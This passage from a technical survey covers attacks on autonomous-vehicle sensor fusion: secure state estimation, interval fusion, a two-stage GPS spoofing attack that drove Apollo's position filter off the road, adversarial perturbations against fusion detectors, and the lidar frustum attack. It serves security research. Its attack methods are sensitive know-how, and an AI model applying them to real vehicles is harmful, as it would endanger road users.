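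A vehicle cannot rely on the last two columns of the table at the same time. Suppose an attacker controls two of the three distance sensors and makes both report 18 metres while the third correctly reports 30. The disagreement still reveals the attack, but a vehicle designed to correct for at most one false sensor will accept 18 metres and discard the only correct reading.

Checking readings over time makes attacks harder to hide. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare static monitors, which check the readings at each moment separately, with dynamic monitors, which also use a model of how the system moves. If a car approaches at a steady speed, a dynamic monitor can identify a sensor that reports 18, then 25, then 11 metres as wrong, even with only one other sensor for comparison. But a careful attacker can report a false distance that shrinks at a plausible rate. With only two distance sensors,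 the monitor then can't tell which one is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that an active monitor, which injects a secret test signal into the system, is no better than a dynamic monitor in the worst case, although it can catch cruder attacks, such as replaying recorded readings.

### The cost of searching for the false sensors

Fawzi and colleagues describe a method that corrects as many false sensors as any method can. It looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This is difficult because there can be so many sets to try. There are about 4 quadrillion ways to choose 20 sensors from 60, for example. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the second part of their study, Pasqualetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about identifying attacks.

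Fawzi and colleagues offer one of the two main ways around this. They minimize the total size of the mismatches between readings and state, rather than the number of false sensors, which computers can do quickly. This faster method sometimes fails where the exact one would succeed. It is guaranteed to correct $s$ false sensors only if, for any difference between two states, every group of $s$ sensors registers less of the difference in total than the remaining sensors do.

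Shoukry and colleagues still solve the exact problem, but with a more efficient search. Their program, IMHOTEP-SMT, gives each sensor a yes-or-no variable for whether it is attacked. One part of the program selects a set of sensors to treat as unattacked, and another checks whether a single state fits all their readings. If none does, the second part looks for a small group of sensors that can't all be right, and the first part never again selects a set containing that whole group. In simulations, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 50 on average, and a further shortcut raised that factor to 75. The fast approximate method gave wrong answers in several of the same tests.

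Noise lets an attacker hide a small falsehood inside a sensor's ordinary error, but Shoukry and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can shift the estimate. The squared error of the estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the squared noise bound, plus a term for the solver's numerical tolerance. The multiple depends on how well the smaller groups of sensors determine the state, so it can be large when the remaining sensors are barely sufficient. Mishra and colleagues handle random noise by running separate filters on different subsets of sensors and searching for a reliable subset.

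A vehicle with three kinds of sensor has only a handful of subsets to try, so it can run these methods fast enough to use them. The shortage of sensors that measure the same thing is a much bigger obstacle than computing time.

### Interval fusion

Real sensors never agree exactly, so a vehicle needs a way to decide whether two readings conflict. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, at least $n - f$ intervals contain the true value. Marzullo's algorithm therefore finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least $n - f$ intervals, and outputs the interval between them. It needs no model of how the system moves.

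Suppose a camera estimates that a car is between 24 and 34 metres away, a radar between 29 and 31, and a lidar between 29.9 and 30.1. The true distance is 30 metres, and the vehicle allows for one false sensor. The fused interval covers the points that lie in at least two of the sensors' intervals, so it runs from 29 to 31 metres. If an attacker makes the lidar report 17.9 to 18.1 metres, the fused interval stays the same. The lidar's interval doesn't overlap the fused interval, so the vehicle can also identify the lidar as false.

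A better-informed attacker makes the lidar report 24.0 to 24.2 metres, just inside the camera's interval. The fused interval now runs from 24 to 31 metres. It still contains the true distance, but it is 7 metres wide instead of 2. The vehicle has no grounds to reject the lidar, because the false interval overlaps the fused one. If the vehicle plans for the nearest possible distance, it will brake early but won't hit the car. The false reading escapes detection because the camera measures distance imprecisely, and the informed attacker that Hallyburton and colleagues describe relies on the same weakness.

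Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gave a machine-checked proof that the fused interval always contains the true value, provided that no more than $f$ sensors are false. Whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful depends on $f$:

| Assumed number of false sensors, $f$ | Greatest width of the fused interval |
|---|---|
| fewer than $n/3$ | the width of some correct sensor's interval |
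| from $n/3$ to just under $n/2$ | the width of some sensor's interval, possibly a false one |
| $n/2$ or more | no limit |

The middle row covers a vehicle with three sensors, one of them false. If the false sensor reports an enormous interval, the result could be useless. Marzullo shows that a vehicle needs four sensors to rule this out, unless it knows how wide each sensor's interval should be and can reject one that is too wide. Marzullo also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an attacker can make them fail together.

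Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt the method to an attacker who knows the algorithm and wants to make the fused interval as wide as possible without being detected. The attacker can move a false interval but not widen it, because each sensor's known precision fixes the width of its interval. As long as fewer than half of the sensors give false intervals, the fused interval is never wider than the combined widths of the two widest correct intervals.

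Ivanov and colleagues also prove that taking over the least precise sensors doesn't worsen the worst case, while taking over the most precise ones can produce the worst case possible for that number of compromised sensors. They conclude that designers should protect the most precise sensors first. The most precise distance sensor is usually the lidar, which attackers can spoof with laser signals.

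The order in which sensors send their readings also matters if the attacker has got into the vehicle's internal network. Sensors often take turns sending over a shared connection, so an attacker who controls the last sensor can see all the other intervals before choosing that sensor's interval. In calculations for systems of three to five sensors, the average fused interval was never wider when the most precise sensors sent first than when they sent last. In one case with five sensors, two of them false, the average width was 6.71 units with the most precise first and 10.32 with the least precise first. Ivanov and colleagues found this pattern in the cases they computed, but it is not a theorem. They do prove that using past readings and a model of the motion never widens the interval. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues,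 2017) addresses how to tell an attacked sensor from one with a brief fault.

### How satellite spoofing took over a fused position estimate

Most vehicles use filters designed for accuracy rather than for secure estimation. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether one such filter, from Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, could withstand false GPS signals. The filter estimates the vehicle's position on a map, to within about 5 centimetres in normal use. It combines GPS, a lidar system that matches laser scans to the map, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation.

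It is a Kalman filter, the standard tool for combining noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next position from the inertial data, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new GPS or lidar position. For a single number, the share of the way it moves is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the filter's uncertainty about its own prediction and $R$ is the uncertainty of the new measurement. If the measurement is nine times as uncertain as the prediction, the filter moves a tenth of the way. If the two are equally uncertain, it moves halfway. A separate test rejects any measurement too far from the prediction.

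This design usually resisted the attack. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false GPS positions, one per second, at each point in a recorded drive. In 76% of these ten-second windows, the worst sequence they found did not shift the position estimate by the 0.895 metres needed to send the vehicle off a local road. The rejection test kept each false step small, and the five lidar positions that arrived between consecutive GPS positions pulled the estimate back. On artificial data without noise, the greatest shift was under 8 centimetres.

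But in 14% of the windows, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred when uncertainty was unusually high in both the filter's position estimate and the lidar measurements. The filter then gave the false GPS positions more weight, and its estimate moved away from the true position. Eventually the correct lidar positions were so far from the estimate that the rejection test, which is meant to exclude bad data, discarded them, and no other sensor could correct the error.

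An attacker can't see when the filter is uncertain, so Shen and colleagues designed an attack that begins with a test. The attacker follows the target vehicle and applies a small constant GPS error until the vehicle drifts unusually far from the centre of its lane. This drift shows that the filter is vulnerable, so the attacker then increases the error rapidly. Shen and colleagues ran this attack on six recorded drives and measured the share of starting moments from which it succeeded within two minutes.

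| GPS attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage attack, best settings for each drive | at least 97% | at least 91% |
| Two-stage attack, settings chosen from other drives | 84.2% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Random false positions (one drive) | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The middle row is the best guide to what a prepared attacker could expect, because nobody knows the best settings for a drive in advance. The attacker would still need practice on vehicles of the same model. Five of the six drives lacked the map that the lidar system needs, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter perfect lidar positions, which should have made the attack harder.

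The researchers did not try the attack on a real vehicle. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the attack drove the vehicle into a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. It also defeated two other filters in every trial, but random false positions defeated those filters at least 72% of the time. Both filters were so inaccurate to begin with that they are poor evidence about commercial systems. It is unknown whether other companies' filters share the weakness, because Apollo's was the only commercial-quality filter publicly available.

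Under the theory of sparse observability, a system can always correct one false sensor only if its state can still be determined after any two sensors are removed. GPS and lidar both measure position, but the inertial unit measures only changes in motion. Without GPS and lidar, the vehicle's position can't be determined unless its starting point is known, so even a better filter could not have guaranteed that the system would correct one false position source.

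Detection is more realistic. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the position estimate with lane markings detected by a camera, which would reveal that the vehicle was leaving its lane. They point out that even a perfect alarm would leave the vehicle without a trustworthy position, so it might have to stop in a motorway lane.

### What carries over to detecting objects

The impossibility results carry over to object detection better than the guarantees do. The impossibility proofs rely on making two different states produce the same readings, which doesn't require linear equations. So if a fusion network has only a camera and a lidar, and an attacker can make either one report anything, the network can't always be right. Real attackers have less freedom. A printed patch, for example, has to work from changing distances and angles, and may leave traces that a network could learn to recognise.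 The theorems therefore describe the worst case and don't show that a particular attack will succeed.

The guarantees depend on how many sensors an attack corrupts, and not all of a vehicle's sensors are independent. If three cameras, a lidar and a radar face the same stretch of road, a vote among the five can tolerate two false sensors, but a patch in view of all three cameras corrupts three at once.

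They also require enough sensors to measure the property in dispute. Only the camera can read the text on a sign, so comparing sensors can't detect a false reading. Lidar and radar both measure distance, so comparing them can reveal a conflict, but it can't show which sensor is wrong unless the camera's distance estimate is precise enough to break the tie.

The proofs also require a model of how the state changes and how it produces the readings. Nobody can write down a matrix $C$ that turns "a pedestrian stands behind the parked car" into the pixels of an image, or a matrix $A$ that predicts when the pedestrian will step out. Control theorists have relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the solver of Shoukry and colleagues to certain nonlinear systems and tests it on a simulated quadrotor drone. *On Attack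 Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System* (Sun, Cho and Hwang, 2022) allows for sensors that report at different rates or with delays, as cameras, lidars and radars do. Both extensions still describe the system with known equations, so they are more useful for estimating a vehicle's own position and speed than for recognising what is around it.

A late-fusion system could treat each detector's finished output, rather than the pixels, as a sensor reading. But the theorems assume that a sensor that hasn't been attacked is accurate to within a known error, and detectors often aren't. In the nuScenes data that Cao, Jaber and colleagues analysed, the camera and lidar detectors both found only about 46% of labelled objects between 10 and 30 metres away, and about 71% of those within 10 metres. Suppose the vehicle also has a radar, which an attacker controls, and accepts only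 objects that at least two of the three sensors report. The attacker can then hide every object that either the camera or the lidar misses without being attacked, even though the vote in theory tolerates one false sensor.

Ordinary misses also make attack detection less useful. The two detectors disagreed about so many objects that a vehicle treating every disagreement as an attack would raise alarms almost constantly. Practical consistency checks must therefore distinguish attacks from ordinary misses.

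The theory applies even less to feature-level fusion, which has no separate detections to compare or reject. A network trained for accuracy on ordinary data is not guaranteed to compute the right answer under attack, even when enough sensors remain uncompromised to determine it.

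## Digital perturbation experiments comparing fusion designs

Nobody can yet prove how a fusion network will behave when an attacker corrupts one of its inputs, so researchers test it. In the simplest experiments, they alter one sensor's recorded data in software, leave the other's unchanged, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. Because these tests are easy to run on several designs, they are the main evidence on whether one way of combining sensors is more robust than another. They don't show that anyone could produce the same changes on a road.

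### Matched models with and without fusion

The best evidence in favour of fusion comes from Wang and colleagues, who posted their study in 2020 and revised it in 2022. They built four detectors from one base network, YOLOv4, and trained them on recordings from Waymo's vehicles. They trained all four from scratch because a network already trained on photographs might have learned to ignore the lidar. One is the early-fusion model described earlier, with five numbers per pixel, and another uses feature-level fusion, joining the features just before the layers that output boxes. The other two use only the camera or only lidar depth. The comparison is fair because all four detectors draw flat rectangles on the image, which a camera-only model can also do. The table gives their mAP before any attack.

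| Model | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Feature-level fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Camera only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Lidar depth only | 0.238 | 0.323 |

The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the network's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(\ldots,\, x_i + \delta_i * m_i,\, \ldots;\, \theta),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i \text{ for attacked sensors, and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

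Here $x_i$ is the data from sensor $i$, $f$ is the network with learned parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ measures the error. The mask $m_i$ limits the attack to one region of the input. The bound $\epsilon_i$ caps the change to any single value, in units of pixel brightness for the camera and in metres for lidar points. There is no common scale for comparing a change in brightness with a 30-centimetre shift in a lidar point, so the results can't show which sensor is easier to attack.

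Wang and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. The first can change the whole image or point cloud. The second can change only what lies inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what a person could do by altering a car. The third is a black-box attacker, who computes the changes on a different model than the one under attack.

When the attack affected one sensor, the fused models kept a higher mAP than the model that used only that sensor. The gap was widest under lidar attacks, where both fused models did far better than the lidar-only model, and under attacks that changed the whole image, where early fusion was much more robust than the camera-only model. Early fusion also clearly beat feature-level fusion under whole-image attacks, but the two were nearly equal under the other white-box attacks. Image changes computed on a different model did less harm than those computed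 on the attacked model. Lidar changes did little harm to the fused models, whichever model they were computed on.

This is good evidence of relative robustness, though some of that robustness may come from the models making little use of the lidar. On KITTI, the early-fusion model barely reacted to lidar attacks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it was using the lidar even less than on Waymo. A network that ignored its lidar would be perfectly robust to lidar attacks but would have no protection against camera attacks. The models also convert lidar points into a dense depth map, which smooths out some of the attacker's changes. When Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD, a published feature-level detector that uses a view of the lidar points from above, both inputs were very vulnerable, the lidar more so than the camera.

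The tests used 202 Waymo images and 118 KITTI images, so small differences between designs mean little. The study also did not test late fusion as this report defines it, because the model Wang and colleagues call "late" combines features.

### When training against attacks backfired

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network more robust. Engineers generate attacks during training and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. It worked for the camera-only model, at least against fairly small changes of the kind used in training. For the fused models, the results on Waymo were mostly disappointing:

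| Data perturbed in training | Effect on robustness to camera attacks | Effect on robustness to lidar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Worse for early fusion, except under very strong attacks; better for feature-level fusion, but only under whole-image attacks | Much worse |
| Image, inside car boxes | Little improvement | Somewhat worse |
| Whole point cloud | Usually worse | Better under whole-cloud attacks, worse inside car boxes |
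| Point cloud, inside car boxes | Usually worse; no change for feature-level fusion | Better under whole-cloud attacks, slightly worse inside car boxes |
| Both sensors | Slightly better for early fusion under whole-image attacks; worse for feature-level fusion | Better under whole-cloud attacks, worse inside car boxes |

Training against attacks on one sensor could make the network more vulnerable to attacks on that same sensor, and usually made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered data. Training against whole-image attacks cut the early-fusion model's mAP from 0.361 to 0.200, and training against whole-point-cloud attacks cut it to 0.301. After training, early fusion no longer had a clear lead over feature-level fusion, and under attacks inside cars' bounding boxes, the fused models lost most of their advantage over the camera-only model.

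Wang and colleagues think that training against an unrealistically powerful attacker made the networks too cautious. In one example, a trained model drew a box that contained the car but was too large to show where the car was with any precision. Restricting the training attacks to car boxes harmed performance less. Models trained with this restricted perturbation on both sensors nearly always did better than models trained with whole-input perturbation, even against whole-input attacks.

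These failures may be partly specific to the YOLOv4 models. When training covered only one sensor, AVOD followed the same pattern, becoming slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. But joint training made it much more robust to image attacks.

### A fused detector that image changes could defeat

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed whether the models in the 2020 version of Wang and colleagues' study were proper fusion models. They described these models as existing parts joined together, with an average precision of 60.3, compared with 71.88 for AVOD, which was designed for fusion from the start. They attacked AVOD by changing the image but not the lidar data.

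Their hiding attack lowers the score of the most confident box around an object until that box disappears, then does the same to the next most confident box until none is left. On 3,000 KITTI samples, the attack hid 94% of the vehicles that AVOD had detected and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists. The creation attack succeeded 89% of the time for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians and cyclists, even though the researchers discarded any candidate box that contained no lidar points. A single patch pattern designed to work on any vehicle hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

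Park and colleagues found that AVOD relied mostly on lidar rather than the camera. They took 600 samples and paired every image with every lidar scan, which gave 360,000 combinations, nearly all of them mismatched. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the lidar. Yet when the image did match the scan, small, carefully chosen changes to the image could make AVOD miss a car that the lidar had measured well. A network's behaviour when its sensors disagree by accident is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. Reliance on lidar did make it harder to create a false object, which took more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding a real one.

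Park and colleagues then tried to repair AVOD. Two of the remedies were a loss function and a fusion layer that Kim and Ghosh had designed to protect networks from noise in a single sensor.

| Version of AVOD | Hiding success | Creation success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on distorted images, such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| Single-sensor noise loss | 87% | 81% |
| Single-sensor noise loss and new fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
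| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

The fusion layer more than halved the success of creation attacks but made little difference to hiding attacks. Kim and Ghosh's two remedies and adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered data. Preparing for bad weather barely helped.

Park and colleagues' results show that fusion can provide far too little protection, but they don't contradict the finding that it helps, because the study didn't attack a camera-only version of AVOD. Park and colleagues also gave the attacker more freedom. They kept changes small where possible but set no fixed limit, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed a limit on the size of the change and measured the damage.

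### Two clean inputs against one corrupted input

A network with three inputs should in principle use the two correct ones to override a false one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested this on KITTI in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, using a camera image, a lidar depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They built one model that joins the three sets of features and another that averages them just before the final detection layer, both with the same type of feature extractor. The table gives average precision for cars, on a scale of 0 to 100.

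| Input attacked | Joined features | Averaged features | Model without the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | 1.6 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 3.1 | 92.8 |

The last column shows that the two clean inputs contained nearly everything needed to find the cars. The fused networks failed because they kept using the corrupted input. Averaging was no better than joining, because one extreme value can shift an average by any amount.

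Yang and colleagues also found that fused models did no better than single-input models under the same attack, which conflicts with the results on Waymo. Attack strength is a likely reason. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels out of 256, while Wang and colleagues trained against changes of 2 and found that every model did badly once whole-image changes became large. If so, fusion lets a network tolerate somewhat larger perturbations, but the network still fails when they become large enough.

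### Camera and radar

The most recent large comparison, from October 2026, covers camera and radar. Zhou and colleagues tested five published models on nuScenes recordings, altering one sensor's data at a time. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. The eight camera perturbations are three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a distortion that imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations falsify distances, add ghost points or delete real ones.

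The table shows how much each model's results changed under six of these perturbations at their strongest settings, calculated from the published scores. Detection columns give the fall in mAP, and distance columns give the rise in mean error. For RC-PDA, which has two sets of camera results, the table uses the set with the smaller initial error.

| Perturbation | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
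|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | −25% | −25% | +130% | +417% | +96% |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | −25% | −25% | +175% | +412% | +333% |
| Camera: extra lens | −26% | −23% | +111% | +280% | +76% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −4% | −8% | +21% | +13% | +17% |
| Radar: 70% of points deleted | −3% | −3% | +4% | +3% | +2% |
| Radar: 50% ghost points added | −2% | −7% | +2% | +2% | +1% |

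Even the mildest vertical motion blur cut RADIANT's mAP by 20% and raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251%. But adding 10% ghost radar points slightly raised both detectors' mAP.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. Radar returns are sparser than camera images, so the networks rely mostly on image features and use radar as extra evidence about distance. The detectors typically propose objects from the image and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes many false points, and the network gives little weight to the doubtful ones that remain. Distance-estimation models use the radar measurements more directly, which is consistent with false distances affecting them more.

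The detection results probably understate the harm that camera perturbations can do, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six. Under nearly every type of strong camera perturbation, RADIANT's mAP stopped falling at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35. A plausible reason is that the models had already lost almost all the detections they could lose in the front view, while detections from the other five cameras kept the average up.

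The radar results probably make radar attacks look weaker than they are, because none of the perturbations was optimised against the models. An informed attacker would place ghost points where they matched an object in the image, and a filter that keeps matching points would let them through. The comparison also had no camera-only model, so the results can't show whether the radar gave any protection. They do show that an intact radar didn't prevent large losses when the camera image was merely blurred.

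### The weak sensor differs between models of the same type

The camera doesn't dominate in every feature-level fusion model. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, inserted a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours and shape to make detectors miss it. They then tested two camera-lidar models with the adversarial cone in one sensor's data and an ordinary cone in the other's. The scores below are the detector's average confidence that the cone is there.

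| Adversarial cone appears in | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

DeepInteraction and BEVFusion both combine learned features, but they responded differently to the attacks. The camera version almost stopped DeepInteraction from detecting the cone but did modest damage to BEVFusion, which was more sensitive to the lidar version. Cui and colleagues optimised a separate cone for each model, so some of the difference may come from the cones rather than the networks.

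An attacker can also delay a sensor's data without altering it. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed one stream by a single frame. For BEVFusion on nuScenes, a late lidar frame cut the mAP for cars from 88.8 to 30.5 on a 100-point scale, while a late camera frame cut it by about 7%. For MVXNet, another camera-lidar model, on KITTI, the lidar delay cut it from 84.1 to 9.7 and the camera delay had almost no effect. Some of this loss occurs because lidar determines an object's position. An old scan puts a moving car where it used to be, and the benchmark counts a misplaced box as a miss even if the network has recognised the car.

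### Whether combining the data later is safer

After some preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues offered an intuitive argument for late fusion. If a network mixes its inputs early, a corrupted input affects how it extracts features from the clean ones, whereas late mixing mostly shields the clean inputs until the end. In their tests, a model had to recognise actions from five video frames, one of them under attack. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% when the model joined the frames at the start, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% when it processed them separately and averaged the outputs.

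*Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reports the same order of robustness for models that combine sound and video. Under perturbations of equal strength, mAP fell from 0.41 to 0.07 with early fusion. Two feature-level designs fell from 0.41 and 0.44 to about 0.2, and late fusion fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

These results suggest the opposite of those on Waymo, where mixing camera and lidar data at the start was at least as robust as joining features. But five frames of one video are nearly interchangeable, and four clean frames can easily outweigh an attacked one. With only a camera and a lidar, an attack on one sensor leaves no clean majority to outweigh it.

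The closest test of all three designs on a driving-related task uses ordinary and thermal cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns that hide a person from both cameras at once, and simulated them on 500 pairs of street images. They attacked one early-fusion, one feature-level and one late-fusion detector, all from the same earlier study, and also a second late-fusion detector that they had not used to design the patterns. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

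| Pattern designed against | Early | Feature-level | Late | Second late detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 99.0% | 11.2% | 96.2% |
| Feature-level fusion | 81.8% | 100.0% | 39.0% | 92.1% |
| Late fusion | 92.8% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Several designs together | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

In the first row, the first late-fusion detector missed only 11.2% of people, but the second missed 96.2% of people wearing the same pattern. The two late-fusion systems therefore differed by 85 percentage points, almost as much as the early-fusion detector and the first late-fusion one. An attacker who prepared for late fusion, or for several designs at once, defeated all the designs. When volunteers wore real versions of the clothing, the late-fusion detector missed the most people, at 79.2%, compared with 76.5% for feature-level fusion and 73.5% for early fusion. Because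 Zhu and colleagues altered both inputs, their experiment can't show how well each design uses a sensor that remains clean.

### No general ranking of designs

The studies control for different things, and each leaves out something that a general ranking would need.

| Study | What it compares | What it holds constant | What is missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Early, feature-level and single-sensor models | Base network, data, attacks | Late fusion |
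| Park and colleagues | Training methods and a fusion layer for AVOD | Base model, data, attack method | Single-sensor models, other designs |
| Yang and colleagues, KITTI | Joined and averaged features | Type of feature extractor, data, attack strength | Early and late fusion |
| *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* | Early, feature-level and late fusion | Task, attack strength | Vehicle sensors |
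| Zhu and colleagues | Early, feature-level and late fusion | Data, attack method | A clean sensor, lidar and radar |
| Zhou and colleagues | Five camera-radar models | Data, perturbations | Early fusion, single-sensor models; networks and tasks differ |
| Cui and colleagues | Two feature-level camera-lidar models | Data, starting object | Other designs; attacks differ by model |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Delays to camera or lidar | Length of delay | Networks and datasets differ |

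These experiments don't support a general ranking of fusion designs. Early fusion is more robust than feature-level fusion to whole-image attacks in one family of networks, but adversarial training removes that advantage. Late fusion is more robust in experiments on video and sound, where the inputs and the task are different. None of these studies compares early, feature-level and late fusion of camera and lidar data with one sensor attacked and the other clean. They also omit cascaded fusion. Park and colleagues excluded it because they considered a design that processes the image first "trivially vulnerable" to image attacks. The comparison between cascaded and joint models attacked with an object on a car's roof belongs in the discussion of attacks on several sensors.

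Even a better experiment might not give late fusion a single rank, because its robustness depends on the rule for objects that only one detector reports. With two sensors, a rule that makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real object also makes it easier to create a fake one. The same pair of detectors could therefore rank first against hiding attacks and last against creation attacks.

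## Experiments in which attacking one sensor defeats the fused system

An attacker at the roadside can realistically either aim a laser at the lidar to add false points or put a printed patch in the camera's view, but can't edit recorded data. Each attack leaves the other sensor working normally, so these experiments are the most direct test of whether one intact sensor protects a vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the lidar, and Cheng and colleagues only the camera. Both studies are mostly simulations, but they limit the attacker to changes that someone could plausibly make on a road.

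### False points that the camera contradicts

Lidar spoofing first worked against detectors that use only lidar. Earlier researchers had added up to 200 false points to a lidar's data, and a cluster of such points 5 to 8 metres ahead often made a detector report a car. Hallyburton and colleagues repeated this attack in simulation on KITTI recordings, using 10 to 200 false points copied from real scans of partly hidden cars. In this naive attack, the camera image may show an empty road where the false points are.

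The naive attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against the fusion detectors Frustum PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, and less than 1% of the time against some detectors. Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet are cascaded designs, so they ignore false points outside the rectangles drawn by the camera detector. AVOD combines camera and lidar features instead, so its resistance depends on what the network learned in training.

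EPNet, another feature-level detector, remained vulnerable. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to report cars that don't exist. Even without an attack, nearly 40% of EPNet's detections on KITTI were false, and it made more than twice as many false detections as AVOD. A detector that reports cars on such weak evidence can probably also be fooled by evidence an attacker has planted.

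These results are the best support for fusion in the spoofing literature. The attacker compromised one sensor without trying to keep the two sensors' data consistent, which is the case advocates of redundancy usually have in mind.

### The geometry of the frustum attack

The same researchers then asked what would happen if the attacker put the false points where the camera couldn't contradict them. A camera forms its image by projection. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, a point that is $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres ahead appears at

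$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number changes neither $u$ nor $v$, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. The image therefore shows an object's direction but not its distance. The frustum consists of all the lines of sight through the rectangle around a car in the camera image.

In the **frustum attack**, the attacker places false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, some metres in front of it or behind it. The frustum has plenty of room for these points. If the real car is 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away, the frustum at 32 metres is 1.8 × 32/25, or about 2.3 metres, wide. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the detector, so this is a black-box attack. The points don't need to be arranged very precisely, since a random cluster worked about as well as the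 outline of a car.

In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine lidar points on it. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points 7 metres behind the car. The detector, Frustum PointNet, then reported a car at the false points and none at the real ones, because it allows only one car per rectangle in the camera image.

The camera correctly detected a car in that direction throughout this example. But only the lidar measured the distance, so the fusion software couldn't use the camera to detect the false data.

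Lidar normally records nothing just behind a car, since the car blocks the laser. Solid-looking points there are close to physically impossible, yet Hallyburton and colleagues found this region more vulnerable to false points than the space in front of the car. They suggested that the networks may have overfitted or that empty space may be inherently easy to fill, but left the explanation to later work. The attack also got past most existing checks for false lidar points, including those that compare lidar with camera data.

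### What 75 million simulated attacks measured

To test how general the weakness was, the researchers simulated the attack on four fused detectors and three lidar-only ones. For each detector, they used every car in the KITTI validation set that it detected without an attack. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200, and their position from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. This produced over 75 million simulated attacks, about 11 million per detector.

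| Fused detector | Design | Success rate of naive spoofing | Cars attackable at 15–40 m | Cars attackable at 40–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet | cascaded | generally under 5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Frustum-ConvNet | cascaded | generally under 5% | nearly 100% | lower |
| AVOD | feature-level | generally under 5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| EPNet | feature-level | higher | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

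The last two columns concern creation attacks, in which the detector reports a car at the false points. They use a different measure from the naive column, so the step from 5% to nearly 100% exaggerates the difference between the two attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues call a car **attackable** if at least one combination of settings worked. Let $S(n,d)$ be 1 if an attack with $n$ points at relative distance $d$ succeeds, and 0 if it fails. A car is attackable when

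$$\max_{n,\,d}\; S(n,d) = 1$$

An ordinary success rate would be the average of $S$ over the settings, which can be much lower than the share of cars that are attackable with at least one setting. If 300 settings each had an independent 1% chance of working, about 95% of cars would be attackable, but an attacker who picked one setting at random would fail 99% of the time.

Other results from the same simulations suggest that the successes weren't mainly flukes of this kind. The average minimum number of points for a successful attack was below 20 for nearly every detector at nearly every distance, and sometimes 2 points in the best position were enough. With 60 points, the share of attackable cars was close to its final level. For AVOD, attack success also varied in a regular way with the settings, rising with the distance to the real car and with the number of points up to a plateau. Frustum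 PointNet needed noticeably more points than the others at middle distances.

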